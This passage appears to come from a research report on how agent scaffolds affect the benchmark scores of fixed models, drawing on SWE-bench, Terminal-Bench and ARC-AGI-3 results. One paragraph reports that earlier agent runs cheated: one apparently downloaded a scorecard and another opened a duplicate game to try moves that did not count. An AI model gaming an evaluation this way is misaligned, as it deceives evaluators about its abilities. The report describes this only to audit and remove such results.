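Some gaps arise because a model requests tools that the scaffold does not have. In Yao and colleagues' test, the scores of nine of the ten models varied by 5 to 9.5 points across seven scaffolds on the tasks without images. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65 out of 100 in OpenCode and 26 in Goose. It kept requesting a file-reading tool that Goose does not have, while other models read the files through the command line. But Yao and colleagues inspected 261 of its runs in Goose and found such requests on only 33 tasks, so the missing tool can directly explain at most about 13 of the 39 points. In some of the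 other failures, the model made the right decisions but never wrote the plan or the files that the task required.

Errors can also stall a run if the scaffold does not report them in a usable form. PI sets no time limit on commands, and Li and colleagues found 34 runs in which the agent waited for a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra sets its own limits on most commands, which may be one reason it did so well in PI. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failed actions. This stopped 48 runs of Kimi K3, which repeatedly left out part of an edit command. Faulty connections to the benchmark can do even more damage. In a study that Liu and Han cite, one scaffold's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when researchers replaced a minimal connection with a full one.

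A strong model can often manage with fewer tools. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code and, in a separate test, the command line. In both tests, Claude Opus 5 solved the same number of the 45 hardest tasks as before, give or take one.

A scaffold that manages context can help a great deal when the context window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two settings of one scaffold on 169 bugs. The plain setting kept the full history and stopped when the window was full. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled up and prompted the model to try something else when it repeated itself. With a window of 20,480 tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 43 bugs in the plain setting and 72 in the other. With 262,144 tokens, it solved 102 and 101. The same changes helped three other models in the small window, so the effect isn't specific to Qwen3.6. But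 windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens are now common, so these changes probably help new models less, except on very long jobs.

Larger token budgets explain little of the difference between scaffolds. Codex and Claude Code did not overtake METR's scaffolds at any budget METR tried, and GPT-6 Astra scored 8 points less in DeepSeek Harness than in PI at more than four times the cost. A limit on the length of a single response can lower scores, though. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on 445 tasks was 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode does not ask the model to continue when a response hits the limit, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, a suggestive but not statistically significant increase.

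Another possible cause is that developers train models in their own scaffolds. Thangarajah (2026), in *DCAS*, reports that open models fine-tuned on records from OpenHands did well in OpenHands and much worse elsewhere, while the same models without this fine-tuning showed no such gap. Liu and Han put the largest loss at 29 points. If training at the leading companies had the same effect, their models should do best in the companies' own products. CAIS's results for Codex fit this prediction, but most of the other evidence does not. Across the three sets of tasks Li and colleagues used, GPT-6 Astra never scored highest in Codex, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest in Claude Code on two. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares developers' own scaffolds with Inspect, a general framework for testing models, on 570 cases. DeepSeek's model did 4.4 points better in its developer's scaffold, GLM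 (a model from the Chinese company Z.ai) did 6.8 points worse, and Claude, GPT and Qwen showed no clear difference.

How much a scaffold helps also depends on the task. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in both mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. OpenCode mainly helped the weaker models on bug repair, but it could help the stronger ones on more open-ended work, such as writing a whole program, apparently because they could use its extra features. Adding features to mini-SWE-agent raised program-writing scores by about 7 points for one strong model and 6 for another. File tools and specialised helper agents gave the most reliable gains, while compressing the context and adding general helpers sometimes lowered the score. Bug-repair tests may therefore understate how much scaffolds can help strong models on larger projects.

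But Hu and colleagues turned off the models' written reasoning, as did Starace in the GAIA experiment. This may have made planning and checking by the scaffold look more useful than they would be for a model that reasons before it acts. In one test by Liu and Han, turning off reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but raised it by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. The test had only 45 tasks, so this could be chance, but it fits the idea that an elaborate scaffold partly replaces reasoning.

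If the best scaffold depends on the model, users could gain by choosing one for each model. Yao and colleagues tested this by choosing scaffolds based on some tasks and measuring the results on others. Compared with using one good scaffold for every model, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points and hardly changed the average score. Avoiding a bad scaffold can raise scores by tens of points, but moving from a good one to the best available usually adds much less.

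### Old and new scaffolds on the same model

All these experiments compare scaffolds that were available at about the same time. To measure upward drift, researchers need to run the same model in scaffolds from different dates. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent for Alibaba's Qwen models. They ran each release twice on 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified.

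The success rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant upward trend across the scaffold's releases. The best result, 39%, came from one of the early releases. Tokens per task rose by over 70% between the earliest releases and the latest, partly because newer releases took more turns and had longer instructions, which the scaffold sent again on every turn.

Liu and Han ran a smaller test with Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hardest tasks. They compared the current release of Claude Code with one from a year earlier, which predates the model, and the number of tasks solved differed by at most one. This suggests that a year of work on Claude Code did little to improve this model's bug repair, although a test with so few tasks could miss a difference of several points.

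Both tests cover ordinary updates to a single product, and the one by Ben Sghaier and colleagues covers only a few months. They provide little evidence about new kinds of scaffold, or about work that takes days, where planning and memory may matter more. Tests of longer work are also hard to build. METR (2026) acknowledges that even its updated set has relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do.

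An experiment can only test methods that have already been invented. In 2024 METR gained 8 points from better tools, prompts and a choice among eight actions. Later that year OpenAI released o1, whose training to reason accounts for the roughly tenfold gain that Epoch AI estimated. That training involves fine-tuning, so it was not a new scaffold, but METR's experiment would also have missed an equally large advance in scaffolds made after it ran.

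## Leaderboard evidence across models, scaffolds and years

Public leaderboards cover a longer period than any of these experiments. Many teams submit results on the same tasks, so entries that use the same model at different dates can show how much its results improved after release. But the teams choose their own scaffolds and budgets and often say little about them, so a difference between two entries can have many causes.

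Most of this history comes from SWE-bench, which gives an agent a real bug report and the project's code and asks for a fix. The agent does not see the tests that decide whether the fix works. The original set has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. SWE-bench Lite is an easier subset of 300, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that programmers checked by hand.

### Minimal scaffolds against the best agents of the day

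The closest thing to a time series is a chart in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It compares the SWE-bench performance of the strongest model of the day in a simple ReAct scaffold with that of the strongest agent, which is the strongest model in the best scaffold that outside developers had built by then. The gap was largest in late 2024, when scaffolding gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate". New models in the simple scaffold did not match the best agent of the previous generation. By late 2025 the gap had begun to narrow.

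The 40% seems more likely to be a relative increase than a gap in percentage points. At the end of 2024, the best public agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified. If AISI used that benchmark, a 40-point gap would put the simple scaffold at 22%, well below the 33% to 49% that other testers got from the same model with simpler scaffolds. A 40% relative increase would put it at about 44%, within that range.

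AISI could not determine why the gap narrowed. Scaffolds may have become less important, scores may have been nearing the benchmark's maximum, or scaffold developers may have needed time to catch up with new models. Scores nearing the maximum could explain much of the narrowing. In log-odds, a rise from 44% to 62% is about the same size as a rise from 80% to 89%, so an 18-point gap would shrink to 9 points even if scaffolds helped as much as before. Both lines also switch to newer models over time, so the chart can't show whether any one model kept improving.

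### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after release

Dated leaderboard entries give a rough history of individual models. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and three months later its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported that the May version solved 33.2% of the tasks with Agentless, the best of the open scaffolds OpenAI tried. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) covers every entry up to 17 July 2025. Seven of the Verified entries used GPT-4o as their only model, with a median score of 27% and a best score of 38.8%. The best public result therefore rose by 5.6 percentage points in eleven months, and later versions of GPT-4o may account for some of that gain.

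Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have improved much more. It scored about 33% in the scaffold built by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) and 62.2% in the best public scaffold they knew of. Their scaffold had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, stopped after 50 messages and made only one attempt. The top scaffolds usually gave the model more tools or more inference compute, and often had separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and retrying.

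Much of this 29-point gap existed from the start. Anthropic reported 49% with its own scaffold when it released an upgraded version of the model in October 2024.

| Date | Result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic's scaffold, at the release of the upgraded version | 49% |
| End of 2024 | Best public agent | 62.2% |
| February 2025 | AgentScope, with a second model choosing among several attempts | 63.4% |
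| July 2025 | No higher entry with this model | 63.4% |

If all the entries used the October version, at least 16 of the 29 points were elicitation gap at release, and upward drift was at most 13 points by the end of the year and 14 by the following July. Nearly all of that drift came in about the first ten weeks. The AgentScope entry also relied on a second model, a Qwen model that its developers had fine-tuned to pick the best attempt.

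The name "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" covers two sets of weights, from June and October 2024, so some differences between entries may come from the model. Testers also got different results from the October version alone. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that runs models in standard scaffolds, lists it at 38.0% on *SWE-bench Verified*, 11 points below the score Anthropic had reported.

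The older model's scores may have stopped rising after February 2025 because Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out that month, not because developers had run out of ideas. Teams that wanted a high score had little reason to keep working on the older model. If a rule prevented anyone from training a successor, developers would have a much stronger reason to keep improving the existing model, so leaderboard histories may understate how long it would go on improving.

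GPT-4 has a longer history, and its largest gain came from a new kind of scaffold. OpenAI noted in August 2024 that GPT-4's results on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold, which looked up relevant files and had the model write a fix, to 28.3% with CodeR, a team of agents. This tenfold increase came with the change from a single answer to a working agent, which developers can make only once. Martinez and Franch list an even higher GPT-4 entry on Lite, at 48.67%, but it is hard to believe because the best GPT-4 entry on Verified, where scores are generally higher, reached only 22.4%. Martinez and Franch took model names from submission titles, metadata, articles and blog posts, so the Lite entry may have used another model as well.

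### Forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast how the gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds would develop. They fitted a line relating a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and then an S-shaped curve relating that rating to the benchmark score. Their "low-elicitation" forecast used only the results of 17 models with their own scaffold, while the "high-elicitation" forecast added the best scores from public leaderboards. For January 2026, they predicted SWE-bench Verified scores of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation (their introduction gives 55% and 85%).

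The low forecast was much too low. According to SWE-bench's news page, mini-SWE-agent had reached 65% with about 100 lines of Python by July 2025, six months before the forecast date. The high forecast, 87%, was probably too high. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of published scores, gives OpenAI's own figure of 80.0% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. A similar list, There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, gives the developers' figures of 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, both from autumn 2025. A more elaborate scaffold may have scored somewhat higher, but reaching 87% would have required a large further gain.

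The forecast by Pimpale and colleagues implied a gap of 33 points. GPT-5.2's 80% is only 15 points above the 65% that mini-SWE-agent had already reached in July, and minimal scaffolds probably improved in between. Most of the models behind the forecast predated reasoning training, which Pimpale and colleagues warned might speed up progress. This training seems to have helped simple scaffolds most.

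They expected simple scaffolds to reach 90% only in January 2028, but Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90% even in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, on the tasks that Liu and Han counted in 2026.

On Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, the two forecasts for January 2026 were 55% and 66%, only 11 points apart. Pimpale and colleagues attribute the small gap to the much smaller effort people had put into improving Cybench scores. The gap on a leaderboard may therefore depend as much on how many people have worked on the benchmark as on what the model can do, and a small gap could mean only that nobody has looked for a better method.

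### Separating the model from the scaffold

Gundlach and colleagues used HAL's data to compare the importance of models and scaffolds across several kinds of task, including programming, web browsing and scientific work. HAL typically runs each model in two scaffolds per benchmark, one designed for that benchmark and a general one in which the model acts by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues started with a regression of this form:

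log-odds of success = a + b × log(price) + benchmark effect.

The benchmark effect is a separate constant for each benchmark, because some are harder than others. This equation explained about half the variation in the scores (an adjusted R² of 0.519, where 1 would mean all of it). Adding a constant for each scaffold increased the share explained by more than adding a constant for each model instead.

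They entered the benchmarks first because most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so a regression without benchmark effects could attribute the effect of easy tasks to the scaffold. But the result depends on which models and scaffolds are in the data. All 18 models come from four leading developers. Adding a very weak model would make models look more important, and adding a scaffold without tools would do the same for scaffolds. The finding is also mainly about performance relative to price, because better models often cost more and controlling for price may hide part of the difference between models.

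In the strongest cases, switching from the general scaffold to a specialist one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues compare this saving with the price of running models at a given level of performance, which they estimate falls about tenfold a year. By that measure, the switch could be worth two years of progress. For a fixed model, a saving this large would let the same budget pay for far more work, even if the highest achievable score stayed the same.

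However, moving from the general scaffold to Open Deep Research on GAIA, the set of assistant tasks, raised some models' scores and lowered others'. DeepSeek V3 and o3 fell far down the ranking. Any two models had only a 58% chance of staying in the same order, close to the 50% expected by chance. On CORE-Bench Hard, the models that did best in another scaffold tended to do worse than the others in Claude Code. But on ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that has the model debug its own programs made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. Across the data, scaffold changes with mixed effects were about as common as changes that helped nearly every model. A scaffold that improves the newest model may therefore not help an older one.

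*How good is your harness?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents another method of separating the two effects and applies it to Terminal-Bench 2.0. To illustrate the general idea behind such methods with made-up numbers, suppose model A scores 50% in one scaffold and 60% in another, while model B scores 60% and 70%. Each model then gains 10 points from the second scaffold, and B leads by 10 points in both. If B instead scored 58% in the second scaffold, that scaffold would help A and hurt B, so no single figure could describe its effect. The paper found some mixed effects of this kind. It also found that choosing the best scaffold raised scores about as much as choosing the best model.

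*Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a similar result from Claw-SWE-Bench, a benchmark that keeps the prompt and budget the same. The choice of scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. These findings seem to conflict with Liu and Han's experiment, in which changing the scaffold altered no more outcomes than rerunning the same one. The results probably differ because Liu and Han compared three scaffolds that all work well, while a wider comparison can include some that suit a model badly.

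The effects of time limits can also be mistaken for effects of the scaffold. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, reports that switching an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered its score by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so the model could do the work in Terminus-2 but had run out of time. The same problem may have contributed to CAIS's results for these two scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* notes that submitters to the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard are not allowed to extend the time limits. A slow scaffold can therefore make a model look less capable than it is.

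### Why the top entries overstate the gains

The best score for a model is partly luck. The 6-point spread between identical runs that Liu and Han cite suggests a standard deviation of about 2 points. Martinez and Franch counted 15 entries on Verified that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as their only model. If 15 teams each ran an equally good scaffold once, with that much noise, the highest score would on average be about 3 points above the true success rate. Teams can also run an agent several times and submit the best result, or adjust the agent after seeing which public tasks it fails.

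Companies made 65 of the 99 entries on SWE-bench Verified, so many submitters have a commercial interest in high scores. Some of the highest scores came from combinations of models. The top entry in July 2025, at 75.2%, used three Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is weak evidence of how much a better scaffold could improve any one of them. It is also hard to check what produced a score. Eighteen of the Verified entries gave no information about the model. *Meta-Harness* (2026), a study of automatically designed scaffolds, could not reproduce the 81.8% that an agent called ForgeCode had reported on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Claude Opus 4.6, possibly because the published code lacked some part of the system. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless developers disclose the scaffold, and cites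 differences of up to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified from the scaffold alone.

Some of the recorded successes are wrong. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write extra tests, then examined fixes that had passed the original ones. One task asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in either of two inputs. The original test covered only the case where both inputs had gaps, so a fix that crashed when only one did still passed. The paper found inadequate tests in 26 Verified tasks and also corrected errors in the software that read the test results. In total, 169 fixes on the Verified leaderboard had passed wrongly, and the corrections affected 24.4% of entries. Inadequate tests on 26 of 500 tasks could raise a score by at most about 5 points, so they can't explain the 29-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they could change the order of close entries.

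Scores can also rise because someone repairs the benchmark. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench tasks and 33.2% of those on Verified, largely because OpenAI had removed tasks with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. The audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, and repairing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking. In February 2026, Epoch AI changed the scaffold, test environment and token limits for its SWE-bench runs together. When it retested key models, their scores rose significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Some of the gain may come from the scaffold, but the other changes make it impossible to tell how much. The SWE-bench team also warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, may not be comparable because the model issues its commands differently.

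Contamination has a less predictable effect on the gap between scaffolds. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models had probably seen SWE-bench tasks in pretraining, since both the bugs and their fixes are public. A model that remembers a fix may do well in any scaffold, which would raise all its scores and could narrow the gap. The gap would widen if only some scaffolds let the agent look up the answer, because those scaffolds would appear better than they are. Epoch AI guards against this by blocking internet access and deleting the part of each project's history that contains the human fix.

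Scaffolds designed for one benchmark inflate gaps more directly. Every SWE-bench task starts with a bug report for an existing Python project, so a fixed sequence of finding the bug, writing a test and retrying suits all of them. That sequence would help much less with designing a new program.

### Passing the tests and being good enough to use

In 2026 METR examined how well SWE-bench scores reflect useful work. It asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 AI-written fixes. The fixes came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 tasks from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. All the fixes in METR's main analysis had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

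The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR treated that 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose fixes the maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even with this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower than on the automated tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed those tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

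Some rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 got only a few more fixes accepted than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected fixes failed only on code quality. METR found weak evidence that the rate at which maintainers accepted fixes was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, though that estimate depends heavily on which models it includes.

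The comparison was harder for the models than ordinary work would be, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would usually revise a rejected fix. METR thinks better prompts and other elicitation could solve many of the problems, which is plausible given the complaints about style. A scaffold could prompt the model to read the project's guidelines, or it could have a second copy review the code before submission.

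Improvements of that kind might not raise a SWE-bench score, since the fixes already pass the tests. A model with fixed weights could therefore become much more useful after its score stopped rising. The score could also rise without a matching gain in usefulness, because a scaffold that retries until its own tests pass may produce more fixes that maintainers would reject. METR used runs from only one scaffold, so we can't tell from its results which effect is larger.

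## ARC-AGI-3 scores of the same models during 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of small video games. During 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the same 25 games ranged from 13% to 100%. Leaderboards rarely show why a model's score went up, but several teams explained in detail what they had changed around the model. Their accounts help to separate upward drift from ability that was already available at release.

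### Games without instructions

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and have to work out what these actions do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. Ten people tried each game, and at least two completed it without training.

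The score depends on how few moves the player makes, and thinking costs nothing. If a typical first-time player who finished a level needed h moves and the model needed a, the model's score for that level is

(h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

A model that needs twice as many moves as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. Differences in score can therefore exaggerate differences in play. For example, a scaffold that only halved the number of moves could raise a score from 25% to 100%.

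Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which it does not publish but has to send to the developers' servers, and it reserves another 55 for a competition. Scores from different sets are not directly comparable, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. Its technical report describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, while its later testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored higher on the public games in the official scaffold, which fits the technical report's description.

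That official scaffold, now called the Standard harness, gives the model no tools and a very short prompt, which states that the model is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that "your entire reply will be carried to the next turn". The model can therefore leave notes for itself in its reply, but the scaffold deletes the private reasoning preceding it. Once the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deletes the oldest messages. One board takes 4,096 characters, so the model can see about 40 past boards at most, and fewer if its moves set off animations. People need about 50 moves for one of the later levels, so the first boards of a level may be deleted before the model finishes it.

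### Scores from March to autumn

At launch, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the semi-private games. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported semi-private scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize studied 160 replays and reasoning records and attributed the failures to the models. In one game, the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to copy a picture. Opus 4.7 had noticed both effects by its sixth move but never combined them. The models also mistook games for Tetris or Breakout and finished levels without learning anything they could use in the next one.

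The same GPT-5.5 scored far higher that month, reaching 58.12% on the public games, when Rodionov (2026) had it write a simulation of each game (*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*). The two scores come from different sets of games, but a difference in difficulty could hardly explain most of the gap.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones in the Standard harness. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the model scored 38.3% on the public games, with about a sixth as much output, after the company changed how the scaffold handled the model's memory. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

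Five days earlier, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) had reported a record official score of 30.16% for that model. ARC Prize had little time, so it tested the model only at High reasoning effort. Outside teams soon reported much higher scores on the public games. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati's *Tycho* (2026) and Han, Hu and colleagues' *VISTA* (2026) both reported 100%. The chip company NVIDIA also reached 100% with AVO, an agent system it had first used to speed up low-level code for its chips. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a scaffold modelled on an earlier research system, PRO-LONG.

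| Model | Games | Who ran it | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | ARC Prize | Standard harness | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI | Reasoning kept, history summarised | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Han and colleagues | VISTA | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Lehmann and colleagues | Tycho | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | ARC Prize | Standard harness | 30.2% |
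| Claude Opus 5 | Public | ARC Prize | Standard harness | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Public | Strands Agents | PRO-LONG style | 99.95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Public | Han and colleagues | VISTA | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Public | Lehmann and colleagues | Tycho | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Public | NVIDIA | AVO | 100% |

Several of these teams compare their result with 30%, a score that combines the two sets of games. On the public games alone, Opus 5's score rose from 40.7% to 100%. Han and colleagues calculated the 40.7% from ARC Prize's scores for individual games. They and Lehmann and colleagues also used a higher reasoning effort than ARC Prize did. NVIDIA warns that the gap in scores does not directly measure its system's contribution. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a rise from 30% to 95.5%, apparently also with Opus 5, and say that their comparison does not isolate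 the scaffold's effect.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which followed later in the year, provides the best comparison because ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself on the semi-private games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports best scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features that a model's developer built for it. Those scores come from different reasoning efforts, but at maximum effort in both harnesses, the model scored 62.7% and 98.6%. The second run cost a third less, so more inference compute can't explain the gain.

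### Checks on the near-perfect scores

The public games have been online since March, so later models may have seen them in training. Han and colleagues say they cannot rule this out for their own results. Memorisation would not explain why the same model did much worse in the Standard harness, but a good scaffold might help the model use what it remembers. Astra's 99.9% is more convincing because it comes from games that were never public.

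An agent with access to a computer can also cheat. Rodionov audited the records from earlier versions of his scaffold and found that one GPT-5.5 run had apparently downloaded a scorecard or similar material about its game from the internet. An older GPT-5.4 run had apparently opened a second copy of a game, where it could try moves that didn't count. He discarded all results from those versions, removed every mention of the benchmark from the agent's computer and cut off its internet access.

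Some scores also come from keeping the better of two attempts. Lehmann and colleagues point out that a system called Schema reached 98.98% by running Claude Opus 4.8 first, then rerunning the games that scored below 80 with the stronger Claude Fable 5, and keeping the better result for each. Tycho's 100% came from one model and one attempt per game.

### Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history

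OpenAI changed two settings. The first was *retained reasoning*, which leaves the model's private reasoning in the conversation after each move. GPT-5.6 Sol then no longer had to work out the game again every turn, and it thought for less time before each move and followed more coherent plans.

The second was *compaction*. When a conversation nears the size limit, the scaffold replaces it with a summary, as Codex does on long jobs. The summary can keep a rule that the model discovered on its third move, whereas the Standard harness would eventually drop both the move and the rule.

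OpenAI did not publish separate results for the two settings, but ARC Prize tested Astra with reasoning switched off, which should have left little or no private reasoning to retain. The Provider Adapter harness still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%, so compaction probably accounted for much of the gain. In the Standard harness, Astra also scored higher with reasoning off than at low effort (17.5%). This may be because a model that cannot reason in private puts more of its thinking into its reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

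These results suggest another reading of ARC Prize's analysis in May. The models may have finished levels without learning the game because their reasoning was not kept from one move to the next. Weaknesses in the models may also have contributed, since GPT-5.5 fell well short of a perfect score even in much better scaffolds.

### Logging the game and simulating it

A scaffold can also keep a record of the game outside the model's context window. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds one text file to two ordinary coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. After every move, the scaffold appends the move, the model's plan and the resulting board to the file. The model can then search the file or write a short program to analyse it, for example to find every move that changed the score.

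With at most 500 moves per public game, this raised GPT-5.5's average score from 24.0% to 41.2%. The average gain across the frontier models tested was 18 points. Most of the benefit came from combining the file's complete record with the ability to run code on it. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read the file, 27.2% with text search added, and 38.3% when it could run Python.

The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't show everything that matters. In one such game, where the player steers two blocks at once through a maze, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five attempts with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In games where the board shows nearly everything, scores were high with or without the log.

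Rodionov's scaffold goes further by having the model write a simulation of the game in Python. The model writes functions that predict the next board from the current board and a move. A checking program runs these functions on all the moves so far and reports any board they get wrong. The model corrects its code, simplifies it, and searches inside the simulation for a sequence of moves that wins the level. Another program plays these moves in the real game and stops as soon as a board differs from the prediction. Only moves in the real game count towards the score, so the model can try thousands of plans in the simulation without affecting it.

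An accurate simulation is not enough to play well. Lehmann and colleagues compared different ways of using simulations with Claude Opus 4.8 on the public games. The model scored 88.49% when it decided whether to have a second agent build a simulation. It scored only 83.07% when the scaffold ordered a repair after every wrong prediction, even though this made the simulations much more accurate. A simulation can predict every board correctly without showing the player's goal. Each version ran only once, so part of the 5-point difference may be due to chance.

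VISTA stores every picture of the game and lets the model reopen and enlarge any of them. It uses no simulation. Han and colleagues added its parts one at a time with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games.

| Scaffold, each row adding to the one before | Score |
|---|---|
| Official scaffold with boards as text | 13.3% |
| Boards as pictures | 47.3% |
| More moves and time | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.8% |
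| Two files for notes | 70.1% |
| All past pictures, which the model can reopen | 94.1% |
| Exact colour values for chosen cells | 99.0% |

The step that replaced text with pictures produced the largest gain, which Han and colleagues take as evidence that vision is important. But the finished system did about as well when they put text boards back in, and NVIDIA reached 100% with text alone. Pictures may have helped so much at first partly because they are compact. A board takes about 4,000 tokens as text and about 308 as a picture, so a model working with pictures can keep far more of the game in its context. The order of the steps also affects how much each one seems to contribute.

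The successful scaffolds differ in how they handle pictures and simulations, but all of them preserve what the model has learned over a long game. This is consistent with Lewis's results for bug repair with a small context window.

### Did the scaffolds reveal ability or add it?

OpenAI argues that the Standard harness hid an ability GPT-5.6 Sol already had. OpenAI trains its models with their past reasoning in view and runs them the same way in ChatGPT and Codex, so deleting that reasoning tests the model under conditions it was not made for. Karten and colleagues argue more generally that a model should fail a test because the task is too hard for it, not because the software discarded its notes.

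ARC Prize had good reason for its strict rules, because people who know the games can put their own insight into a scaffold without realising it. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build scaffolds using only three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, a scaffold from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the scaffold. As an extreme case, ARC Prize published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also notes that its human testers had no scratch pad and could not run code, so the score of an agent with those tools measures the model and tools together.

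The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that after OpenAI published its result, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

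ARC Prize has since decided to publish scores from both of its harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models that all have the same minimal interface and must choose for themselves what to write down. ARC Prize still believes that a future system with general intelligence should succeed under these conditions. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it.

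OpenAI has the stronger case on retained reasoning and compaction. Neither setting gives the model information about the games or a new tool, and Astra's semi-private score rules out a scaffold fitted to games its designers had seen. Simulations are a mixed case. The model writes the simulation code itself, sometimes without instruction, as GPT-5.5 did in the maze game, so the skill of writing it was in the weights. But the search through thousands of possible plans happens on an ordinary computer.

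The distinction matters for ranking models, but much less for estimating how capable a capped model could become, because someone trying to get the most from a fixed model would both keep its reasoning and let it run code. On that view, the Standard harness score understated GPT-5.6 Sol's capability by more than 80 points on the public games.

### How much of the rise was drift

Very little of the improvement seems to have come from methods developed after release. OpenAI was already using both settings in its own products when ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 25-point gain from them was part of the elicitation gap at release. The methods that took Claude Opus 5 to 100% were also largely in place before most people could use it. Lehmann and colleagues had finished their comparison with Opus 4.8 by 13 July, eleven days before ARC Prize published the score for Opus 5.

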